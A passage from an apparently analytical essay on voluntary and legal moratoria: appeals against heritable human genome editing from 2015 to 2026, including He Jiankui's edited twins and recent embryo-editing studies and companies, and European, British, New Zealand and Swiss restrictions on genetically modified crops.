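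Dozens of other organisations then issued their own statements. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) compared 61 statements and found that about two-thirds opposed heritable editing for the time being. Its table lists only nine that expressly called for a moratorium and three that expressly rejected one. The other 49, including the March 2015 appeal and the summit statement, did not clearly do either. Only five encouraged societal consensus as the summit had. Scientists who spoke of "the moratorium" in these years were therefore summarising a widespread opinion, and the statements behind it set different conditions for going ahead.

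In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing could be acceptable one day if regulation was effective and researchers met ten further conditions. Researchers would have to show, for example, that they were trying to prevent a serious disease and that there was no reasonable alternative. They could change a gene only into a version associated with ordinary health, and they would need plans to follow the children for many years. According to Zou and colleagues, the committee called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition. The German Ethics Council noticed that the debate had subtly shifted from calling heritable editing impermissible as long as the risks were undetermined to calling it permissible if they were determined.

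### He Jiankui's announcement

In November 2018, just before the second summit began in Hong Kong, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced the birth of gene-edited twins whose father had HIV. He Jiankui had used CRISPR on the embryos to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. A court later revealed that a third edited child had been born.

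No international moratorium existed at the time, and China's rules against the practice carried no penalties, according to Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up* (2019). He Jiankui maintained that he had followed the American committee's 2017 recommendations, and he had expected a much warmer reception. Doudna thought it unclear whether he had understood what the consequences would be.

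Ignorance can explain only part of He Jiankui's conduct. He and two collaborators forged ethics documents, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, so he must have suspected that a proper review would stop him. But the vague norm did help him afterwards. He could point to a list of conditions and say that he had met them, whereas it would have been hard to claim compliance after breaking a moratorium with set dates.

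He Jiankui's university fired him. In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, under a law that was not written for gene editing. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

The summit's organisers judged the risks "too great to permit clinical trials" at that time, but in the same statement they wrote that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". So the first known defection did not persuade them to postpone planning for the restraint's end.

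### The 2019 proposal and its critics

Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries thought that the norm needed clearer terms. They published their proposal in *Nature* in March 2019. The signers included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had helped to invent CRISPR editing, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. Their plan had four steps:

1. For a fixed period, perhaps five years, no country would allow any clinical use of heritable editing.
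2. Governments would use that time to discuss the scientific and moral questions and to set up an international framework, with a coordinating body that might belong to the World Health Organization (WHO).
3. A country that later wanted to allow heritable editing would first hold a public discussion lasting perhaps two years.
4. It would go ahead only if it found broad agreement within its own society.

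Each government would join voluntarily and make its own final decision. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, told the Los Angeles Times that the US government supported the call. Two European societies of geneticists and fertility specialists supported it too.

Doudna had declined an invitation to sign. She told BioCentury, for *Talk less, do more* (2019), that a moratorium was "of indefinite length and provides no pathway towards possible responsible use". This was unfair to the first stage, which had a suggested length of five years, but it reasonably described what followed. Nobody had explained how a government would recognise broad agreement, the fourth step, so a country could complete the five years and get no further than that step. Doudna also worried that the word "moratorium" would discourage discussion, although the signers wanted a pause partly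 to allow time for it.

She also complained about enforcement. In Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, she argued that the time for a moratorium had passed and that scientists who crossed the line should lose their funding, their laboratories and the right to publish. George Church, the Harvard geneticist, noted that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter than the proposed voluntary system, and he wanted stronger "carrots and sticks". Konstantin Severinov, a biologist who worked in both Moscow and New Jersey, predicted that some Russian scientists would ignore anything Americans organised.

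Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired a WHO committee on gene editing, asked who had the authority to impose a moratorium, how they would enforce it and how they would decide that it was over. The proposal answered her first question by having each government act within its own borders, and it relied on national law for enforcement. National law was adequate in a country with a capable regulator, but much less so in one where unproven stem-cell treatments were already common.

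BioCentury's editors had a more practical objection. Eric Lander, the lead author, had explained that resolving the safety questions and agreeing on rules would take about five years. The editors replied that nobody had committed money, chosen laboratories or settled the criteria for success. They proposed an international research programme, which they compared to the space station. Without one, governments could know little more about safety after five years than they did before.

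As the theory of moratoria predicts, the promise of a later review let people with opposite hopes support the signers' moratorium. Marcy Darnovsky, head of the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, supported its goals but favoured a permanent prohibition. Lander could imagine allowing heritable editing for parents who would otherwise inevitably pass on a disease.

In April 2019, 62 people, organised by the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, asked the US government to lead a binding global moratorium. The US health secretary had not replied by October. In July, the WHO asked regulators not to allow further work for the time being, but it avoided the word "moratorium".

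If governments had adopted the five-year pause in March 2019, it would have ended in March 2024. The next prominent call came in May 2025, when leaders of three organisations for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year halt. They cited safety, the lack of a proven medical need and the danger of eugenics, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. They also proposed that funders withdraw money from researchers who broke the halt, and that governments strengthen their laws and refuse patents on the relevant techniques. Refusing patents would directly reduce the reward for being first, which the earlier appeals had not addressed.

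| Date | Who made the appeal | What they asked for | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | A group of biologists and others | Scientists should discourage clinical attempts | Better knowledge of safety and efficacy |
| December 2015 | Organisers of the Washington summit | No clinical use yet | Better knowledge and broad societal consensus |
| February 2017 | US National Academies committee | No trials yet | Effective regulation and ten further conditions |
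| November 2018 | Organisers of the Hong Kong summit | No trials yet | A "translational pathway", still to be defined |
| March 2019 | 18 scientists and ethicists | A voluntary pause by governments | About five years, then a decision by each country |
| April 2019 | 62 scientists and industry representatives | A binding global moratorium | Societal consensus |
| July 2019 | WHO | No approvals by national regulators | Proper consideration of the implications |
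| May 2025 | Leaders of three cell and gene therapy organisations | A halt with sanctions | Ten years |

### The laws and funding rules behind the norm

The appeals in the table had no legal force, but most people who might have defied them were also subject to national rules. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. The 2019 signers counted about 30 countries with laws that prevented it directly or indirectly. The difference matters because a policy without a law behind it may carry no penalty, as in China before 2018.

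China has since closed much of that gap. In 2019 it introduced fines of up to $15,000 and a five-year research ban for scientists who broke the rules, and their institutions could lose their medical licences. Later amendments to the Civil Code and the criminal law prohibited implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Zou and colleagues still find that several agencies have overlapping responsibilities, and that patients and the public have little part in making the rules.

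The United States has no explicit ban on heritable gene editing, but a clinical trial needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Congress forbids the agency to consider any application that involves heritable changes to an embryo. The prohibition is a rider, a condition attached to the annual budget, so it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. Its effect resembles that of the 1980 expiry of the ethics board for embryo research, because even a researcher with excellent safety data would have nobody to submit it to. In August 2025, some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might lead to a change.

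For three decades, a separate US law has barred federal funding for most research that creates or destroys human embryos. China's main science foundation likewise refuses to spend public money on heritable editing. Neither rule stops a company or a private foundation from funding such work. Universities usually send embryo studies through the same ethical reviews as federally funded research, but US law does not require this, as the bioethicist Megan Allyse explained in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

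Journals can withhold the recognition that academic scientists want, and they typically check a study's ethical review before publishing it. They have less influence over researchers who post results online first, and even less over a company trying to sell a service.

### Whether the births broke the norm or strengthened it

Scientists punished He Jiankui and kept the restraint, as they had after Martin Cline's unauthorised gene therapy in 1980. No country has since approved heritable editing, and nobody is known to have created another edited child. China made its rules much harsher. The 2025 call came partly from the gene therapy industry, whose members had a commercial interest in showing they had nothing to do with people like He Jiankui.

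Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, was an early test of the restraint. In June 2019 he announced that he intended to create more gene-edited babies, and he admitted that he was tempted to go ahead before the Russian government had worked out its rules. The next month the WHO issued its statement, which many people read as a rebuke. By October Rebrikov had said that he would wait for approval from the health ministry. Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that he had never received it and had not done the experiment, though he may have had other reasons to wait.

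Other developments point towards a gradual loosening. In 2020 an international commission with members from ten countries set out the steps that should come before clinical use, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". He Jiankui cannot have started this trend, because the American committee had described an acceptable trial, and the German Ethics Council had noticed the change in attitudes, before the twins were born.

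On balance, the births strengthened the norm by turning a vague expectation into a rule with visible penalties, at least for anyone who goes ahead without official approval. They did not produce agreement that heritable editing should never be approved, and many of those who condemned He Jiankui had never held that view.

However, the world learned of the twins because the man responsible announced them. A clinic that expected prison instead of fame would keep quiet, so harsher penalties make another such birth less likely but also harder to discover.

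### Companies that want to edit embryos

From 2025 the pressure on the norm came mainly from entrepreneurs. In August 2025 Cathy Tie told NPR about her company, then called Manhattan Project, which was the first to announce that it would pursue gene-edited babies. She wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, recruited a prominent fertility doctor and other scientific advisers in October and closed soon afterwards. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company with similar plans, also stopped work in late 2025. Both companies blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to a *WIRED* article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part. In March 2026 Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics.

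Preventive has far more money. Lucas Harrington, a gene-editing scientist who trained in Doudna's laboratory, announced it in October 2025 with $30 million, the largest known investment in heritable editing. According to a reporter interviewed by KQED, its backers include Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the family office of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The reporter also said executives had privately discussed finding a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called that inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until preclinical research had shown the technique to be safe.

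If he keeps that promise, Preventive will be following the 2017 version of the norm, in which safety research comes first and clinical use may follow. But unless a regulator reviews the evidence, the company will be judging its own research. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics reports that Preventive has looked at locations abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be more flexible. A founder who moves the work to a permissive country can break no law and still do what the appeals were meant to prevent.

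None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy. Two of the first three failed within months, and neither cited the norm as the reason. The norm may still have contributed by making investors and partners hard to find, but the available accounts do not show that it did.

### The Columbia experiments

On 1 June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) online before peer review. In 2020 Egli had found that embryos often failed to repair the cuts that ordinary CRISPR makes through both strands of DNA, and that some lost an entire chromosome. In the new study the team used base editing, which nicks one strand and changes a single letter. They targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. They reported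 much better results than in 2020 and found no large deletions at the edited sites.

They also reported several problems:

- Seven of the nine embryos that they examined cell by cell for the PCSK9 edit were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edit. A fertility clinic tests a few cells from an embryo's outer layer, so it could not be sure what the cells that form the fetus contained.
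- The guide for the haemoglobin genes led the editor astray. It changed DNA at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and at one of them almost as often as at the target. The PCSK9 guide was far more accurate.
- When the researchers supplied the editor as RNA, none of the 19 embryos developed beyond the earliest stage. About a third of those that received it as a protein developed much further.

The version *Nature* published on 9 September was less encouraging than the preprint. Large deletions did occur after base editing, although much less often than with CRISPR, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. In some experiments every cell carried the intended edit, but unplanned changes elsewhere still produced mosaics. Egli concluded that it was "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients, and hoped the study would discourage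 anyone from trying.

The preprint had already shaped the debate for three months. In that time, bioethicists writing for The Hastings Center warned that the preprint could make embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than the evidence justified. The later finding of large deletions supports their concern.

The study's financing added to the controversy. Its funders included a Czech research institute, a stem cell foundation and Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that one co-author, Nathan Treff, was also chief clinical officer of Nucleus Genomics, which will support the next stage of the research. Nucleus screens embryos for genetic disorders and makes predictions about traits such as height and intelligence. A spokeswoman described the company as "a natural pathway for eventually bringing technologies like this into clinical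 care". But Stepan Jerabek, the lead author, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the scientists wanted to understand how embryos repair DNA and had not set out to develop a method for modifying people.

Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a kind of "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories. She said the Columbia team may have broken it, and feared that the work "opens the floodgates" to enhancement. Egli disagreed, arguing that the toxicity his team had found could not be justified without a medical need.

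The published appeals contained no such agreement. The 2015 summit supported laboratory research on embryos, and the 2019 proposal exempted it. American scientists had not always held back either. A team in Oregon edited viable embryos in 2017, as Scientific American's *Embryo Gene-Editing Experiment Reignites Ethical Debate* reported, and Egli's own CRISPR experiments followed. Researchers in China had used base editing on embryos since 2017. If Komor's agreement existed, it was unwritten, and several laboratories had already ignored it.

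Komor's concern about what might follow was better founded. Scientists would learn to edit embryos safely through laboratory research, so each success makes a future defection easier and more tempting. The boundary between research and reproduction is clear in principle, but the same experiments serve both. Embryo research also does not answer Guttinger's objection. As Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said, "the real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of the child".

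### Arguments over the rules in 2026

The Columbia preprint prompted a new call for restraint. In June, Knoepfler (2026), a stem cell scientist, argued for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. Knoepfler proposed it as a new step eleven years after the first appeals, which suggests that those appeals had settled little. In October, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson wrote in a medical journal asking for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

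Britain combines public support for laboratory research with an explicit ban on edited babies. In June 2026 a team led from the University of Cambridge used base editing to show that embryos need a gene called NANOG to develop normally. This was basic research within the law. Wellcome, a charity, paid for most of it, and the government's Medical Research Council contributed (University of Cambridge, 2026). The following month, *The Guardian* warned that lifting the ban could have dangerous and unethical consequences. *‘Clamour to tinker with human germline must be resisted’*, published by The Christian Institute, which campaigns against heritable editing, reported the warning with approval. Parliament would have to change the ban, so British scientists know who can end their restraint, whereas the international appeals never gave anyone that power.

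South Africa came closest to loosening its rules. Its 2024 research guidelines took a more encouraging tone towards heritable editing than other countries had. After scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected, the national ethics council withdrew the guidelines' section on it in 2025. A meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

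Some bioethicists want to reconsider the principle behind the prohibition. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reported in November on an argument by Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that the usual case for prohibition weakens if scientists can make an edit reversible. Their argument addresses the fear of permanent changes to later generations. It addresses less fully the risk to the first edited child, whom an error could harm before anyone reversed it.

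### Screening and somatic treatment as alternatives

Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already avoid passing it on. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests them and transfers one without the disease. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and the disease requires two, on average three embryos in four will not have the disease. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why anyone would prefer a risky new technique to one that doctors had used "safely and effectively 15 million times since 1978".

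Somatic editing offers a second alternative, since it treats the patient after birth. In 2023 the FDA approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder using base-editing molecules made for that child, whom Zimmer describes as cured. These highly visible benefits came from work that every major appeal permitted.

The American committee made the lack of a reasonable alternative one of its conditions for a trial, so each improvement in screening or somatic treatment makes heritable editing harder to justify and can strengthen the restraint. Egli made a similar point in September 2026, saying that when safer ways to prevent a disease exist, "gene editing is not the method of choice". Brokowski had questioned this standard in 2018, asking why the existence of an alternative should prevent people from choosing to edit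 their own embryos.

The alternatives also have gaps. Screening cannot help if each parent has two faulty copies of the same gene, because every embryo will inherit the disease. It can also leave a couple with too few embryos. Jerabek and colleagues point to the low rate of live births after such testing, and suggest that editing might one day give couples more embryos to choose from. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* noted that a patient who receives somatic treatment can still pass the mutation to a child. These families forgo real benefits because of the restraint, though there are few couples whom screening cannot help at all.

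Success with permitted work can also make the restricted work look like the next step. The Columbia team chose its targets partly because researchers had already tested the guides in somatic cells. Harrington argues for editing embryos because people who are already ill are difficult to treat, while an embryo has fewer cells to correct and the disease has not progressed. Egli is cautious about safety but also argues that editing embryos is more efficient. Nucleus, which sells the main substitute for heritable editing, is paying for research that could let it add editing to its service.

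Each reading fits a different group of insiders. Companies that develop somatic treatments have an established business that another scandal over edited babies could damage. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents many of them, argued in 2017 that money spent on somatic treatment would help patients sooner, and its chief executive joined the 2025 call for a ten-year halt. Preventive has no somatic treatment to protect, and Nucleus hopes to combine screening with editing. The model of defection would predict this difference. The somatic companies may also believe that heritable editing is wrong, and their public statements don't show how much of their position comes from that belief and how much from their interests.

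## Moratoria on genetically modified crops

GM crops were already on the market, and the EU had approved some varieties for sale, when European governments began to restrict them. The restraints that followed took very different legal forms. In Britain and New Zealand, the industry agreed to wait. EU governments withheld approvals without declaring a moratorium, and Swiss voters added a moratorium to their constitution.

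### Britain's agreement with the seed industry

In 1998 English Nature, the British government's adviser on wildlife, warned that herbicide-tolerant GM crops could harm the countryside. Farmers can spray such a crop with weedkiller to kill every other plant in the field, which may leave insects and birds with little to eat. Ministers agreed to test for this harm on working farms, but they could not simply forbid commercial planting in the meantime. An EU marketing consent applied in every member state, and a government needed evidence of risk to override it. FWi's *Government delays GM crops* (1999) reported that ministers had written to every Labour MP explaining that a moratorium would breach European law.

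Ministers asked the industry to wait instead. In autumn 1998 plant breeders promised to introduce no insect-resistant GM crops for three years, according to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. They would grow herbicide-tolerant crops on a few farms at first, alongside conventional crops for comparison. FWi's *GM moratorium to be extended?* (1999) reports that companies had also agreed not to plant commercially for a year. SCIMAC, the body that represented the industry, included biotechnology companies, seed breeders, farm suppliers and the National Farmers' Union, according to Tasker's *Government approves new GM code* (1999).

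In March 1999 the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that officials wanted the companies to hold off commercial planting until the farm trials showed it could begin (Hansard 1999). Blair publicly supported GM crops and favoured a freeze only if the companies chose it. An aide told The Independent that this was "a matter for the industry."

The one-year agreement ran out in October 1999 before the two sides had agreed on another. Meikle (1999) reported in the *Guardian* that companies were still seeking the approvals they needed to plant well before 2002, and that Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, wanted a legal moratorium. The gap lasted only about two weeks, in autumn, so it hardly tested the companies' restraint. The government announced a new three-year agreement on 5 November (Hansard, 1999). Brown (1999) described it in the *Guardian* as a victory for English Nature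 and the environmental lobby.

Under the terms given in Hansard (2001), nobody would plant GM crops widely until the trials were complete, and companies would not seek direct commercial benefit from the trial fields. According to an answer in Hansard (2000), the limit was 20 to 25 fields per crop per year. The agreement also covered crops that already had EU marketing consent, including a herbicide-tolerant maize.

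This was a voluntary moratorium in the strict sense, but the companies gave up less than it seems. As late as March 2004, no GM crop had all the approvals needed for commercial cultivation in Britain. The maize still lacked a place on the national seed list and clearance for its weedkiller, so its owner had agreed not to sell something it could not yet legally sell. In return, the industry got large public trials that might win its crops acceptance. One opponent called the agreement a "fake moratorium" that kept GM crops alive while ministers tried to change public opinion, according to a press report republished by IATP, an American farm policy institute.

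Most of the trials had finished by the end of 2003. On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose commercial cultivation of the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the trials. It would accept the maize, provided farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and the company monitored changes in weedkiller use on conventional maize (Hansard, 2004).

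John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, objected that the maize comparison was invalid because farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine. The EU was phasing out this weedkiller because it was highly destructive to wildlife, and almost any alternative would have looked good beside it. Beckett replied that independent scientists had reassessed the result in *Nature* and found it still valid. She also pointed out that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials had both been conventional, which raised questions about how farmers managed all their fields.

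The agreement ended much as its terms required, but no commercial planting followed. On 31 March Bayer abandoned the maize, which it owned. The company complained that the government's conditions would cause "yet another open-ended period of delay", according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. A government spokesman told The Independent that it was a commercial decision and that ministers did not apologise for tough EU rules. Companies had kept their promise while the trials lasted, but they gained little when the moratorium ended.

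### New Zealand's agreement during its Royal Commission

New Zealand's moratorium began with an offer from the biotechnology industry. In October 1999 the Green Party presented Parliament with a petition from 92,000 people for a royal commission on genetic modification. A royal commission is the country's highest form of public inquiry, and the incoming Labour government agreed to hold one. In February 2000 the Life Sciences Network, an industry group, offered not to apply for commercial release until the commission had finished, according to Scoop's *Moratorium Offer Appreciated* (2000). The group wanted field trials to continue.

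The government also got the main scientific and commercial organisations to hold back applications for most field tests from 14 June 2000, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*. The official notice, New Zealand Gazette's *Voluntary moratorium discussed between government and persons involved, gm organisms*, stated that the commitment had "no legal status or binding effect", but warned that the government could legislate if anyone breached the commitment.

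The notice let the environment minister exempt a field test under strict controls. An applicant could argue, for example, that the test served a medical purpose or that delay would destroy the value of a large investment. Tests that already had approval could continue. These terms spared the researchers with the most to lose from waiting, and the threat of a law gave other researchers a reason to comply.

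Some applicants went further than the notice required. Forest Research, a state-owned institute, had already applied to test GM trees outdoors. It went ahead with the public hearings but promised not to start the trials until the moratorium ended, "in order to be seen to be acting responsibly", according to Scoop's *Forest Research agrees to voluntary moratorium* (2000). The regulator approved both its applications that December.

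Compliance was easy to check because the moratorium only required people not to lodge applications without an exemption. A promise not to experiment would have been much harder to verify. Sustainable Future's *The History of Genetic Modification in New Zealand* (2008), a think tank's account, reports that a survey of research institutions in May 2000 found 113 cases of GM work without proper approval. The moratorium also did not address accidental planting. In November 2000 officials discovered that farmers in three regions had planted imported maize seed containing GM material. The government first intended to destroy the crops but then let the farmers harvest and sell them.

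The commission received more than 10,000 submissions and reported in July 2001. It rejected both a GM-free country and unrestricted use, and recommended that New Zealand proceed carefully under the theme of "preserving opportunities". The organisations continued the moratorium for two more months while ministers considered the report. In late August, 10,000 people marched in Auckland to press the government to keep GM organisms out.

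At the end of October the government allowed applications for field trials again but announced a two-year legal bar on commercial release. "We cannot stop science in its tracks," the prime minister, Helen Clark, told reporters, according to Reuters (2001). The Life Sciences Network welcomed the decision as pragmatic. It had regained the field trials it wanted to keep, and Parliament wrote into law the pause on commercial release that the network had offered voluntarily.

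The legal bar expired in October 2003, again with little effect in the fields. Sustainable Future found that by 2008 nobody had released a GM organism and the regulator had approved only two more outdoor experiments. The ordinary approval rules remained strict enough to deter most applicants. In May 2026 Steele, a reporter for the broadcaster RNZ, wrote that disagreement between parties was still slowing a government bill to loosen those rules.

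### The European Union's approval stop

The EU's suspension of approvals depended on its voting rules. Under a 1990 directive, a company first submitted a new crop to one member state for review. If other states objected, the decision went to the EU institutions, where governments voted by qualified majority, a weighted vote that a large enough minority can block. The twelve governments that opposed new approvals in 1999 could therefore maintain a moratorium without winning a vote for one, and nobody could end it without satisfying them. Herzog and Parson add that several states banned crops that already had EU approval, using a clause meant for new evidence of risk.

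The EU's delay in approving GM crops cost American, Canadian and Argentine exporters sales, and in 2003 their governments complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU answered that its conduct was the "reasonable attitude of a prudent government" facing scientific uncertainty. The WTO panel rejected this defence in September 2006. It found that the EU had operated a moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay, and that several national bans were not based on adequate risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe, or on whether the EU could require approval before sale.

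The ruling changed little for European farmers. The EU had already resumed approvals under rules that let officials act when governments could not agree. Most of the new approvals were for imports, and nine states still blocked cultivation on their own territory in 2013.

In 2015 the EU gave its members a more secure way to refuse GM crops by letting them forbid farmers to grow an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Nineteen of the 28 members used this right for all or part of their territory. At the time, farmers in the EU grew only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain. In late 2014 Herzog and Parson had seen signs of a bargain in which national bans would be accepted in return for easier approval at EU level.

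The approval stop needed a blocking minority in every vote, whereas an opt-out has no expiry date and needs only the continued support of one government. Opponents of GM crops lost the EU-wide suspension but gained more durable restrictions in the countries where they were strongest. Herzog and Parson suggest that the suspension may have been better for the EU as a whole than the available alternatives, given how bitterly its members disagreed.

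### Switzerland's repeated extensions

In November 2005 about 56 percent of Swiss voters, including a majority in every canton, approved a five-year moratorium on GM farming. It allows field trials under strict controls. GM food and feed need official approval before sale, and SECB lists one soya and three maize varieties as approved. Food may also contain unintended traces of an unlicensed GM organism, up to 0.5 percent of an ingredient, if another country has authorised the organism and it poses no danger.

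Parliament has extended the moratorium five times.

| Year of decision | New end date | Main reason for more time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | To finish a national research programme |
| 2012 | End of 2017 | To write rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | No agreement on those rules |
| 2021 | End of 2025 | To prepare rules for gene-edited plants |
| 2025 | End of 2030 | To finish a law on gene-edited plants |

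In 2012, the research programme's scientists reported finding no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic engineering. They expected the available crops to bring Swiss farmers little economic gain. The original reason for the moratorium was gone, but Parliament extended it anyway, much as the whaling commission kept its moratorium after a reassuring scientific report. Each extension had a clear end date, but the condition for letting the moratorium expire kept changing, from knowledge of the risks to rules for growing GM and conventional crops side by side, and then to a law on newer techniques.

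Broad support helps to explain why the Swiss moratorium has lasted. According to the Swiss Federal Council, every canton and farmers' organisation favoured the first extension in 2009, as did consumer and environmental groups. Researchers and some business groups opposed it. Herzog and Parson expect insiders to resist a moratorium that comes from a conflict over principles, but in Switzerland the insiders disagreed, and most of the people who would have grown the crops wanted the restriction. Swiss farmers have high costs and cannot easily compete with imports on price, so a reputation for GM-free produce may have been worth more to them than GM seeds.

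By 2021 the Swiss argument was about gene editing. The lower house voted 144 to 27 to extend the moratorium for all GM plants, but a narrow majority in the upper house wanted to exempt edited plants without foreign DNA. The two houses agreed to keep the full moratorium and told the government to draft separate rules based on risk (naturalsciences.ch, *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*).

The rules were not ready in time, so in 2025 a parliamentary committee proposed extending the moratorium to the end of 2027, and the government asked for 2030. The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, with one abstention, as bluewin reported. In the upper house nobody voted against and two members abstained, according to Swissinfo. Some of those who voted for more time wanted to keep GM crops out, while others wanted a law that would allow gene-edited plants. A short extension suited both groups as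 long as neither had the votes for what it wanted.

### Why the restraints lasted

The best-supported explanation is that most Europeans gave up very little by forgoing GM crops. The first GM crops tolerated weedkiller or killed insects, which could save farmers money and work but made no obvious difference to shoppers. Even the farmers' gains were uncertain. The British prime minister's strategy unit studied the available crops and concluded that they offered only "some small and limited benefits" to farmers in the United Kingdom, though later ones might offer more. The Swiss government likewise saw "no urgent requirement" for GM food among producers or consumers. Conventional food was plentiful, so people already had a complete substitute.

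Trade also kept down the moratorium's cost to European livestock farmers, who went on buying large amounts of imported GM soya because the halt on approvals did not affect products that already had consent. Cutting off their feed would have turned a powerful group against the moratorium. Medicine was exempt as well. Beckett reminded Parliament that about a million people depended on GM insulin, and that makers of vegetarian cheese used a GM processing aid. She was defending the technology, but the continued availability of these products probably helped sustain the restraints too, because nobody had to give up a medicine to keep GM crops out of the fields.

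Some producers gained from restrictions on GM crops. A Liberal Democrat MP told Beckett that Cornwall wanted to become a GM-free zone "to obtain market advantage". In New Zealand, where food made up about 42 percent of exports in 2001, more than 5,600 properties had joined the GE-free register by 2008. Organic farmers feared that pollen from GM fields would cost them their certification. Some farmers would lose their GM-free reputation if the restrictions failed, so they had a reason to defend them year after year.

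Mistrust made people less willing to accept reassurance. During the mad cow crisis, British officials insisted that beef was safe before scientists linked it to a fatal human disease. Herzog and Parson say the resulting loss of trust in the food industry was one reason for Europe's opposition to GM crops. But that loss of trust cannot be necessary for lasting restraint, because New Zealand never had a case of mad cow disease and its restraint has proved just as durable. More information did not always reassure people either. The organisers of Britain's public debate on GM crops suggested that people not previously involved became more hostile as they learned more.

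New Zealand researchers warned that the country would fall behind, and Fonterra, its largest company, threatened to move dairy research abroad if the government curtailed GM work. The Royal Commission thought that a completely GM-free country would lose skilled scientists. These warnings may have been right, but voters could not easily check them. The public barely notices when a scientist emigrates, and people don't miss crops that were never developed. Fonterra also had a reason to exaggerate while the government was still deciding. Clark said afterwards that the company would not move any research because of the new policy.

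The warnings had some effect on policy. New Zealand's government reopened field trials partly to keep its biotechnology from falling behind, and Switzerland never closed them. In both countries, researchers regained or kept field trials, the activity they cared about most, while commercial growing stayed on hold. Seed companies had no similar benefit, but they could sell in other countries, so Bayer could keep the technology after giving up its maize in Britain.

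### Gene editing and the EU law of 2026

New genomic techniques (NGTs), the EU's term for gene editing and related methods, reopened a question that governments had largely settled by leaving it to each country. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants altered by newer techniques were subject to the GMO rules of 2001. The following year governments asked the European Commission for a study, which found in 2021 that those rules did not suit many edited plants. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, which Parliament and governments adopted on 17 June 2026. It will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the 2001 rules.

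The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants with targeted changes to their own DNA, or with added DNA from plants that breeders could cross with them. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules. The law divides the edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have only changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. For category 1, the law limits the size of each change, the number within a gene and the total number in the plant, with a higher total for species that carry more copies of their genome. All other edited plants belong to category 2.

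| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Authorities check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Label on seeds | Yes | Yes |
| GMO label on food | No | Yes |
| National bans on growing the crop under GMO law | No | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. Parliament requested this exclusion, according to its press release, reprinted in Europe Sun as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Legislators argued that herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, and that insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. They acknowledged that the herbicide problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique". The British industry had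 agreed to delay or restrict the same two traits in 1998.

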